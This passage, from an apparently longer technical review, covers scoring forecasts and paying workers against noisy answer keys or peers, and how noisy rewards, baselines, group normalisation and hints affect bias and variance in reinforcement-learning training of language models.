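The term p(1 − p) is the randomness of the event itself, and the rest comes from the key. At p = 0.99 the event has almost no randomness, so the key's errors dominate. Separating a forecast of 99% from one of 95% takes 99 questions with a perfect key and about 4,500 with the key that is wrong 20% of the time. The number also depends on the direction of the errors. With J still at 0.6, it takes 166 questions if the key's only errors are false positives, because there are hardly any true noes to mark incorrectly, and about 6,700 if its only errors are false negatives.

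Asking for forecasts of the key and converting them afterwards with p = (forecast − FP)/J does not avoid this noise, and the number of questions needed stays the same. Under the Brier rule, forecasts of the key are closer together by a factor of J, which shrinks the expected lead by a factor of J² and its noise by a factor of J. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the same as under the corrected rule. This method also requires forecasters to know the error rates.

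Scoring against an uncorrected key can still be useful for a one-off screening for overconfidence. When the key's errors are symmetric, the uncorrected score favours cautious forecasts, so it exposes overconfidence quickly. If the true probability is 70% and J is 0.6, it needs 29 questions to separate an honest forecaster from one who says 90%, while the corrected score needs 262. But the same bias gives the honest forecaster a worse score on average than one who says 60%, so the uncorrected score is unsuitable as a standing reward.

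### Error rates that are slightly off

If the designer misestimates the key's error rates, the corrected rule is no longer proper. The forecaster's best report becomes (Pr(z=1) − FP′)/J′, where the primes mark the designer's estimates. Suppose the key errs 20% of the time and the designer assumes 15%. Someone who believes 70% then does best to report 67%, and someone who believes 99% does best to report 92%. The swing is also smaller, at 0.6/0.7 of its size under the right correction, so correcting too little reduces noise but adds bias.

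Estimating the rates takes items whose true answers are known, and it takes many more of them when J is small. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that

2 · log(4/η) / (δ²J²)

known yeses and as many known noes are enough to estimate J to within a fraction δ of its value, except with probability η. For an error of 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 2,400 of each at J = 0.6 and 22,000 of each at J = 0.2.

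### A key that is noisy but unbiased

Some imperfect keys need no correction. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier result by Witkowski and others, who scored forecasts against an estimate of the event's probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the true probability is p and the estimate x is right on average. Then the expected value of the score −(q − x)² for a forecast q is −(q − p)² minus the variance of x, so the best forecast is p. A yes-or-no key with errors can't be right on average for every p, because its answer is yes with probability FP + J·p.

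An unbiased estimate of an event's probability can be a better answer key than the event's actual outcome. The outcome of a 70% event has a standard deviation of 0.46. If a panel's estimate of the probability is right on average and has a standard deviation of 0.1, separating forecasts of 70% and 60% takes 16 questions instead of 336. If the panel is 3 points too low on average, separating them still takes only 100. But if the panel's average falls below 65%, scoring against it favours the 60% forecast. It is hard to find an estimate whose bias is known to be small when nobody can check it against outcomes.

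### Why the correction often changes nothing in training

A verifier that gives a language model's answer a reward r of 1 or 0 is also an answer key with errors. If its error rates are constant, they can be corrected for by replacing r with (r − FP)/J, where FP is the false-positive rate and J is the true-positive rate minus FP. The corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, but its signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged because the correction only shifts and rescales r. If J is also positive, the answer most likely to be right earns the highest average reward even from the faulty verifier, whereas a forecaster can change a report to suit a faulty key.

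El Mansouri and colleagues themselves point out that group relative policy optimization cancels the correction entirely. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the shift, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale.

The scale does matter when training also includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus this penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) with a perfect verifier and by exp(J/β) with a faulty one. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5. A perfect verifier leads to 65% right answers, a verifier with J = 0.6 to 45%, and one with J = 0.2 to 27%. Dividing the reward by J or multiplying the penalty by J restores the 65%, because only the ratio of reward to penalty matters.

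Correction can also change which behaviour gets the highest average reward if error rates differ between kinds of answer. For example, a checker might never accept a wrong answer but reject half of all right answers written as decimals. If a model is right 80% of the time with decimals and 60% with fractions, its average reward is 0.4 for decimals and 0.6 for fractions, so training favours the worse method. Doubling the reward for accepted decimals restores the right order, but the standard deviation of the decimal reward is then 0.98, compared with 0.4 under a perfect checker. A correction based on the average error rate over both formats would still favour fractions.

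### Corrections tried on language models

Cai and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), proposed two corrections. The backward correction undoes the errors in the reward and needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates. Like the surrogate rule, it becomes noisy as J shrinks. The forward correction adjusts the model's updates instead and needs only the false-negative rate. That rate can be estimated during training by having a small verifier model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over an uncorrected rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

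El Mansouri and colleagues first tested their correction on errors they injected themselves. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and flipped each correct verdict at random with fixed probabilities. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by its standard deviation, so it does not cancel the correction. The table shows accuracy in percent.

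| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row. On a harder set of problems, it added between 0.5 and 6.7 points for three somewhat larger models. After correction, the average update is the same as with perfect verdicts, so the 18 points that the Qwen model still loses at J = 0.1 come from noise, not bias. The Llama results are harder to explain, because the corrected model beat the one trained on perfect verdicts by up to 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regularizer. The gain could also be due to chance differences between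 runs, since Gupta and Joshi list the El Mansouri paper among several whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

The more realistic test used reward models as verifiers. To estimate their error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues held out 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. One reward model had a J of 0.46 and the other, AceMath-7B-RM, 0.59. Accuracy rose by about 2.3 points for the Qwen model with either verifier, and by 4.5 and 6.7 points for the Llama model. On programming problems, with a verifier that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

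The correction with AceMath-7B-RM used one pair of error rates for all problems, so it only multiplied the reward by 1.70. Dividing the penalty by 1.70 would have given the same optimum, so the 6.7-point gain is better evidence that the penalty was too strong for the weakened reward than that the correction repaired the verifier's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi note that the experiments also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

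The standard method does divide by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues replace this divisor with an estimate of what it would be if the verifier made no errors. They subtract the variance that the errors add, and set a floor because the estimate can be negative in a small group. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. They also tried correcting the reward while keeping the usual divisor, which by their own algebra gives the same update as no correction. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. Since the updates are equivalent, the fall is more likely to be variation between runs, though they read it as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. The fall is larger than every gain the paper reports for this model with real reward models.

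### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

The forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested it on a different kind of error. They took their wrong answer keys from the mistakes of the model they then trained. They started with supposedly wrong answers from earlier work, found that 16.4% were right or failed their checks, and kept 12,769 problems with wrong keys. When half the keys in the training set were wrong, the forward correction did not consistently beat uncorrected training, even with the true noise rates. Neither did four other changes to the algorithm. All five methods ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean keys.

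J helps explain the failure. When the key to a problem is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate for that problem is 1. J is then 1 − FP − 1, or −FP, where FP is the share of wrong answers that match the wrong key. That share can be large because the key is a mistake the model tends to make. The average J over all problems may be well above zero even though wrong answers earn more reward on average than right ones on these problems. A correction that uses one pair of error rates for all problems cannot reverse this, and a designer who knew which problems were affected could simply drop them. The same reasoning suggests that the backward correction and the method of El Mansouri and colleagues would also fail here if they used average rates, but Zhu and Kang did not test either.

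They found similar results with human errors. In a sample of 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, they had to correct 372 of the answers. Five models trained on the original answers did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Adding the forward correction to training on the original answers did not close the gap. The models still did 5.1 to 16.3 points worse, and one did significantly worse than it had without the forward correction.

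### Other people's answers as the key

Peer prediction pays people without an answer key, based on how their answers relate to those of others. The simplest version pays two workers when they agree, but it fails even with honest colleagues if one answer is much more common. Suppose 95% of images are harmless and workers judge each image correctly 90% of the time. When a worker thinks an image is harmful, there is still a 64% chance that an honest colleague will call it harmless, so the worker earns more on average by calling it harmless too. Workers would also be paid every time if they all called every image harmless.

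Under the first peer prediction method (Miller and others, 2005), honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each worker's best strategy if the others are honest. But the designer has to know how the workers' observations are related, and dishonest equilibria also exist. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the surrogate scoring paper, cites experiments in which groups reached a dishonest equilibrium more often than the honest one.

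Liu and Chen treat a randomly chosen colleague's answer as a faulty key and work out its error rates from how often workers agree. They give each task to three workers and measure three frequencies: how often one worker says yes, how often two both say yes, and how often all three do. Suppose the truth is yes for 70% of tasks and workers err 20% of the time in each direction. The three frequencies are then

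- one yes: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62,
- two yeses: 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.46, and
- three yeses: 0.7 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.2³ = 0.361.

If the workers had guessed at random but said yes just as often, both would say yes only 38% of the time, so the extra agreement shows that they know something. Liu and Chen prove that the three frequencies determine both error rates and the share of tasks whose true answer is yes, provided the designer knows whether yes or no is more often correct. Without that knowledge, the designer can't tell honest workers from workers who invert every answer. If everyone always says yes, the equations give J = 0 and nobody is paid. With enough tasks and workers, honesty is each worker's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as every worker uses the same strategy on all tasks.

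This estimate of J is very noisy when workers answer poorly. Agreement exceeds chance by p(1 − p)J², which is 0.076 at J = 0.6 and 0.0084 at J = 0.2. The excess reaches two standard deviations after about 38 tasks at J = 0.6 and 3,500 at J = 0.2. The designer needs that many tasks just to know that the answers contain any information, and the payments still carry the factor 1/J.

The method also assumes that workers' errors are independent given the true answer. If they all copy a web page that is wrong 20% of the time, they always agree, and the equations estimate the page's error rate as zero. A worker who investigates and finds the right answer then loses money whenever the page is wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no payment based only on workers' reports can prevent this. Replacing the workers with language models may make the problem worse, since one study that Gupta and Joshi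 cite found that nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Determinant Mutual Information

Another approach avoids estimating error rates by paying two workers according to how much information their answers give about each other. The measure of this information must be zero when the answers are unrelated, and neither worker should be able to raise it by changing their answers, whether at random or by a fixed rule. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, study which of these measures a designer can estimate without bias from a limited number of shared tasks.

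Determinant Mutual Information, which Kong proposed, is one such measure. For yes-or-no answers, define

D = Pr(both say yes) · Pr(both say no) − Pr(only A says yes) · Pr(only B says yes).

The average payment is proportional to D². If the workers err independently, D equals p(1 − p) · J_A · J_B, so the average payment rises with each worker's J. A worker who inverts a random 10% of answers multiplies D by 0.8 and the average payment by 0.64. A worker who always says yes reduces the average payment to zero. Inverting every answer changes only the sign of D, so the average payment is the same as for honest answers.

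Two shared tasks are enough to estimate D. The pair scores +1 if the workers agree on both tasks and say yes to one and no to the other, −1 if they disagree on both and each says yes once, and 0 otherwise. This score averages 2D. Two more tasks give a second, independent score with the same average, so the product of the two scores averages 4D². The payment must use the square because D can be negative, in which case a worker paid by D could gain by inverting every answer.

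Aznag and colleagues prove that with three or fewer shared tasks, the only unbiased payment of this kind is always zero on average. The average of any payment based on k tasks is a polynomial of degree at most k in the probabilities of the four possible answer pairs. This polynomial must be zero whenever D is zero, so D divides it. It must also never be negative on either side of D = 0, so D² divides it. Since D² has degree four, a polynomial of degree three or less can meet these conditions only if it is zero everywhere. With four or five tasks and yes-or-no answers, D² is the only possible measure up to scale, and with six or more tasks there are others.

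The incentives depend on the estimate being unbiased. Estimating D from a few tasks and squaring the result would, on average, pay even a worker who guesses at random, because squaring makes errors in either direction positive. Shannon's mutual information, the classic measure of this kind, cannot be estimated without bias from any finite number of samples.

### Reducing the noise without adding bias

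Some of the noise in the four-task payment comes from the arbitrary choice of which tasks to pair, since the order of the tasks means nothing. Four tasks can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and averaging the payment over all three leaves its expected value unchanged. For two workers who err 10% of the time on tasks with equally many yeses and noes, this averaging cuts the variance by 40%. Aznag and colleagues prove that for any number of tasks from four up, exactly one unbiased estimator does not depend on the order of the tasks, and that it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator that uses a fixed number of tasks. They give a formula for it in the yes-or-no case.

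An estimator that sometimes stops before using all its tasks can have even lower variance. Aznag and colleagues also let the number of tasks be random, and they use the quadratic scoring rule to construct a measure that needs fewer than three tasks on average. Payment depends on how much one worker's answer improves a forecast of the other's. No measure of this type has an unbiased estimator with a fixed number of tasks, so a designer who uses one must accept that some cases will need many more tasks than the average.

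Suppose a designer wants to tell a careful worker, who errs on 10% of tasks, from a careless one, who errs on 30%. Half the true answers are yes, each worker does a separate set of tasks, and the colleagues they are compared with err on 10% of tasks. For each of the choices above, the table gives the number of tasks per worker at which the expected difference in pay reaches two standard deviations.

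| Basis of payment | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| True answers | 30 |
| Agreement with an honest colleague | 58 |
| D², four tasks at a time, fixed pairs | about 510 |
| D², four tasks at a time, averaged over pairings | about 300 |
| D², all tasks together | about 60 |

The payment that resists manipulation is roughly as informative as simple agreement when each pair of workers shares about 60 tasks. When they share only four, its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.23 even after averaging over the pairings, compared with 0.52 for agreement. Agreement therefore does better when pairs share few tasks, but only if workers stay honest, because in this example honest workers agree 82% of the time and workers who always say yes agree every time.

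### Whether the payment measures quality

A payment that makes honesty the best strategy can still be a poor measure of an individual's work. Under D², a careful worker paired with a careless colleague has the same expected pay as a careless worker paired with a careful one, because the payment depends on the product of their J values. Pairing the worker with more colleagues removes this unfairness, but adding tasks with the same colleague does not. The surrogate rule avoids it by dividing by the colleague's J, so the expected score depends only on the worker's own accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested their payments on 14 sets of human forecasts and found that they reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other methods that work without an answer key.

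Burrell and Schoenebeck named this property in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021), which studies how reliably payments measure the quality of workers' reports. They simulated peer grading, where students could reasonably object to a mark that depended on luck. Most payments proposed in the literature measured quality poorly, and those that measured it best were highly susceptible to strategic reporting. In some cases, adding a realistic statistical model of how graders err improved both accuracy and resistance to manipulation. If a teacher can mark some of the work, an alternative is to pay only on the marked items, but this has its own noise problem, which a later section covers.

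## Reducing noise in policy gradients, with and without bias

Policy gradient methods train a model by sampling its outputs and making each one more or less likely according to its reward. Developers use them to train language models on scores from answer checkers and reward models. The updates are noisy even when every reward is exact, because they depend on a random sample of outputs. Any noise in the rewards adds to this. Some ways of reducing the noise leave the average update unchanged, while others shift it.

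### The basic estimator

A policy with adjustable parameters θ produces output y with probability π(y), and the output earns reward R(y). The expected reward is J = Σ π(y)R(y). Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is ∇J = Σ R(y)∇π(y). A learner cannot sum over every possible output, but ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y). The gradient is therefore the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of

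R(y) ∇log π(y).

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples an output, calculates this quantity and moves the parameters in that direction. If R is noisy but correct in expectation, the average update is still correct.

A baseline is an amount b that the learner subtracts from the reward. It changes the average update by

−b Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = −b ∇Σ π(y) = −b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. The proof requires b to be independent of the sampled output, though b may depend on the prompt or on other samples.

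Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions that earn rewards of 101 and 100. Each action has a logit, a number that makes the action more likely as it rises. For the first action's logit, ∇log π is 1/2 when the policy samples the first action and −1/2 when it samples the second. The true gradient is 1/2 × 1/2 × (101 − 100) = 0.25.

| Baseline | Gradient if first action sampled | Gradient if second action sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
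|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | 50.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Without a baseline, it takes about 160,000 samples for the average gradient to be two standard deviations from zero, while a baseline of 100.5 makes the gradient from a single sample exact.

A baseline doesn't remove noise in the rewards themselves. If each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10, each sample's gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 5 even with the best baseline, and it takes 1,600 samples for the average estimate to be two standard errors from zero.

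A baseline that depends on the action can remove the learning signal. If the first action always earns a reward of 101 and the second always earns 100, subtracting 101 when the policy samples the first and 100 when it samples the second makes every update zero.

### Baselines for language models

The usual baseline is the value function, the expected reward for a given prompt or situation. According to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it gives almost the lowest variance possible. Nobody knows it exactly, so training methods estimate it in different ways.

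Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the value. For language models, the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained. Choi, Ahn and colleagues say in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) that this roughly doubles the memory and computation needed.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no critic. It samples G answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other G − 1 as the baseline for each answer. Because the samples are independent, the update is correct on average, but the baseline adds noise. Compared with using the prompt's true expected reward as the baseline, the variance of the reward minus the baseline is twice as large with two answers per prompt and 14% larger with eight.

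Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each answer's reward, including that answer's own reward in the average. This baseline depends on the sampled output, so the proof above does not cover it. The harm is slight, because the reward minus the group average is exactly (G − 1)/G times the reward minus the leave-one-out average. In the two-action example with G = 2, the policy samples the same action twice half the time, and both methods then give an update of zero. Otherwise, RLOO gives 0.5 and the group average gives 0.25. On average, RLOO therefore gives the correct update, 0.25, and the group average gives half of it, 0.125.

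Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, conclude that the two baselines are equivalent in practice because a larger learning rate makes up the difference. This applies to GRPO when it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If training reuses old samples and clips the weights it gives to individual tokens, the two updates stay proportional, but subtracting either baseline can introduce bias.

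### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A larger group gives a better baseline, but for a fixed number of samples it leaves fewer prompts in each update. Choi and colleagues calculate the cost. Let W be the variance of the gradient among answers to the same prompt, and V the variance of the average gradient among prompts. With B samples in total and m per prompt, the variance of the update is

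(W + mV)/B.

For a given baseline, the variance is lowest when every sample comes from a different prompt. If V is a tenth of W, for example, sampling eight answers per prompt gives 64% more variance than sampling one.

To test this, Choi and colleagues held the baselines fixed by calculating them from eight extra answers to each prompt. Gradient variance was consistently higher with eight answers per prompt than with one. The gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains, as one would expect if gradients differ more between kinds of task than within one.

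With only one answer per prompt, there are no others from which to calculate a baseline, so Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, predicts one from the model's internal states. It fits a linear regression that predicts the expected reward for a prompt from the hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, together with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token (a word or part of a word). POISE samples two answers per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer it is used to evaluate.

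The table shows average scores over 17 benchmarks after training on six domains. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all the same.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

RLOO with two answers per prompt did about as well as DAPO with eight, even though its baseline is much noisier. The greater number of prompts appears to have made up for the worse baseline. The comparison with RLOO at the same allocation of prompts and answers is a cleaner test of the predicted baseline, which added 1.7 and 1.6 points over RLOO.

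Choi and colleagues also tested a baseline that depends on the answer. In a separate experiment on mathematics, POISE reached 50.1%, but a version that predicted each baseline from the answer's own hidden states reached only 40.7%. Those hidden states carry information about whether the answer is right, so the baseline is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and subtracting it removes part of the signal.

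The best allocation may depend on other settings. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), which studies how to choose training prompts, found that the learning rate and the balance between prompts and answers per prompt could each change which selection method looked better. Earlier comparisons had generally fixed both.

The number of answers can also vary by prompt. If prompt i has a gradient standard deviation of σᵢ and receives nᵢ answers, the total variance is Σσᵢ²/nᵢ. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that, for a fixed total number of answers, this variance is lowest when nᵢ is proportional to σᵢ. For two prompts with standard deviations of 3 and 1 and eight answers in total, an even split gives a variance of 2.5, and a split of six and two gives 2.0. Uneven allocation adds no bias if each prompt still counts equally in the update, but averaging all the answers together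 would give more weight to prompts with more answers.

Minimizing variance alone can favor sampling only one answer for a prompt, which teaches the model nothing. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate and uses it to decide how many answers, n, to sample. For GRPO without division by the standard deviation, its variance formula is proportional to (n − 1)/n². This is zero at n = 1 because a lone answer's reward equals its group's average, so the update is always zero. The method therefore sets a minimum number of answers per prompt.

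### Exact averages and reused gradients

Replacing a sampled quantity with its exact average also reduces noise without adding bias. The general result is the Rao–Blackwell theorem, one of three that *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) surveys. Averaging an unbiased estimate over the part of the randomness that carries no information about the unknown quantity keeps it unbiased and never increases its variance. For example, the first of n coin tosses is an unbiased estimate of the chance of heads. Averaging over the order of the tosses gives the overall share of heads, which has 1/n of the variance.

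Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, apply the same idea to the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The exact penalty at each position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. The usual shortcut is to estimate it from the one token the model sampled. Zhang and Ba calculate the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one additional sample, which leaves the estimate's average unchanged.

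A simpler version ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so its penalty misses changes among unlikely tokens. In a synthetic test, this biased version had a smaller error than the unbiased one only up to a critical sample size, as the crossover formula in the first section predicts. With k = 32, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 42.2% with the biased penalty and 42.3% with the unbiased one.

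A learner can also reuse its previous gradient estimate. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) studies methods that compute gradients for both the old policy and the new one from the same small batch of runs, then use the difference to update the old estimate. Because the two gradients share the same runs, much of their noise cancels. The methods weight the runs to correct for the change of policy, and they keep the weights small by drawing the runs from a mixture of the two policies.

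They prove that this needs on the order of 1/ε² runs to come within ε of the best achievable reward, apart from logarithmic factors. The known guarantee for plain policy gradients is on the order of 1/ε³ runs. Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of runs by about 100 instead of 1,000. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on 1/ε² in the worst case, because the learner cannot remove the environment's randomness by processing its data differently.

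The guarantee assumes that the gradient can be near zero only where the reward is nearly the best possible. Large neural networks may not satisfy this assumption. In experiments on balancing a pole and on a simulated swimmer, Cesani and colleagues found that one version of the method reached high rewards in fewer runs than plain policy gradients. They did not test language models.

### Value estimates in place of later rewards

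In a task with many steps, most of the noise in judging an action can come from what happens afterwards. A learner can reduce it by bootstrapping, which means replacing the later rewards with an estimate of their total. If V is the estimated value function, γ the discount on future reward and r the reward at step t, the one-step estimate of how much better the action was than average is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

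This is biased if V is wrong about the next state. The error favours actions that lead to states V overrates.

Generalized advantage estimation uses a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to mix the one-step estimate with longer ones:

δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first term remains. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, all the value estimates cancel except −V(sₜ). This term is a baseline, so errors in V don't bias the policy gradient. For λ between 0 and 1, with γ = 1, an error e in the value of the state k steps ahead shifts the estimate by (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹e.

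The effect of λ on bias therefore depends on how long the errors in V last. The table assumes 100 steps, each adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. It compares an error that affects only the next state with one that is the same for all 99 later states.

| λ | Standard deviation | Share of next-state error that remains | Share of persistent error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
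| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0% | 0% |

Setting λ to 0.95 removes about two thirds of the noise and leaves only 5% of a brief error in V. But if V consistently overrates everything that follows a certain action, almost all of the bias remains.

Choi and colleagues compared POISE with a version of PPO that trains a token-level critic and uses generalized advantage estimation. On mathematics, the model scored 25.8% before training, 49.3% after training with PPO, and 50.1% after training with POISE. The small gap between the two methods suggests that any bias from the critic did little harm there, though the experiment did not vary λ or measure the bias directly.

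### Shorter horizons

Lowering the discount γ also reduces noise, because it gives later and noisier rewards less weight. If each step's reward has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of 31.6, compared with 7.1 for the discounted total at γ = 0.99.

If the designer wants the undiscounted total, discounting makes a correct reward biased in the first section's sense, because it favours actions that are rewarded early. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 1.5 after 50 steps. At γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 0.91, so training favours the worse action. At γ = 0.995 it is worth 1.17 and training favours the better action, but the standard deviation rises to 10. Unlike the bias from λ, this bias remains even if the value function is perfect.

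A language model usually receives its only reward at the end of an answer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 and an answer of 3,000 tokens, the first token would get credit for only 5% of that reward, and the model would have an incentive to finish early. Han and Hu therefore describe the standard problem for language models without a discount.

Ignoring later consequences did help in one case, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The full penalty for each token counts its own divergence and that of every token after it. A token-level penalty counts only the token's own divergence, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero for the penalty alone. This biases the gradient toward choices that lead to larger divergence later in the answer.

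Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-level version for long reasoning. In their search experiments, GRPO with this penalty scored 31.2%, or 34.8% when the reference model was a moving average of the model being trained. WARP, an earlier method that also uses a moving average but applies the full penalty, scored 10.6%. Other differences between the methods may account for part of the gap.

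### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation keeps updates on a similar scale from prompt to prompt, but it also changes the objective. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In large groups, the division therefore multiplies the value of a small improvement on that prompt by

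1/√(p(1 − p)).

This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that standard GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts rather than the average of p.

For a single prompt with right and wrong answers, both objectives rise with p, so right answers still become more likely, but the bias affects trade-offs between prompts. Suppose an update raises success on one prompt from 1% to 2% and lowers it on another from 50% to 47%. Average success falls by one percentage point, but the arcsine objective rises, because the gain on the first prompt counts for 0.083 and the loss on the second for 0.060.

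Dr. GRPO omits the division in response to this bias toward very hard and very easy prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains the objection with a group of eight answers that splits seven to one. With seven right answers and one wrong, division gives the wrong answer a weight of −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong answer in an even split. But the lopsided group still has less total influence than the even one, measured by adding up the absolute weights of all eight answers. The totals are 1.75 and 4 without division, and 5.3 and 8 with it, so division raises the lopsided group's influence from 44% to 66% of the even group's. The guide therefore exaggerates when it describes the method as responding most strongly to prompts that are almost decided and barely at all to contested ones.

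Dr. GRPO also removes a length bias. Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This favours long wrong answers over short ones.

Discarding groups with identical rewards has a similar effect to dividing by the standard deviation. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the weights of individual answers in the remaining groups are biased, and that the division rescales this bias without removing it. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so the average update for each prompt grows without changing direction. With eight answers per group, refilling the batch with mixed groups multiplies the average update by 1.8 at a success rate of 10% and by 1.01 at 50%.

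The division can do more harm when an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers. Division moved where training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained 9-billion-parameter models landed within 0.01 of the prediction. But on a set of opinion questions, dividing made no clear difference with two answers per group and was only slightly worse with four.

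Favouring hard prompts may sometimes help a model learn. Zhang and Ba tried several objectives that give more weight to prompts the model rarely solves, and models trained on some of them learned faster than with the standard objective. A designer who wants the highest average success has reason to drop the division, but the evidence does not show that weighting prompts equally is always the fastest way to get there.

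### Hints from outside the model

Some training methods add hints, such as parts of an expert's solution, to the prompt. The model then produces more right answers, but they come from a different distribution than its answers without hints, so the gradient is biased. Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, analyse an update that gives weight λ to the gradient from answers with hints and 1 − λ to the gradient from ordinary answers. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in generalized advantage estimation.)

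Let σ² be the variance of the ordinary gradient. Let D = R²δ²T, where R is the maximum reward, δ measures how far the hints shift the distribution of answers and T is the length of an answer in tokens. The paper bounds the squared bias by λ²D and the total squared error by

(1 − λ)²σ² + λ²(σ² + 2D).

Torres and colleagues conclude that hints help when D is much smaller than σ², and they give the best weight as σ²/(σ² + D). However, the bound is smallest at half that weight. If a hint caused no bias, the two gradients would be equally good and the best weight would be 1/2, but the published formula gives 1. At the published weight, the bound always equals σ², the same as with no hints.

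Even at the right weight, the bound does not show that hints are worth using. The mixed update needs two groups of answers. Using ordinary answers for both groups would reduce the variance to σ²/2 without bias, and the bound for the mixed update is never lower than that. If D equals σ², for example, the bound is 0.75σ². The paper also predicts that hints should receive less weight as training goes on, but only because it uses T for both the training step and the length of an answer.

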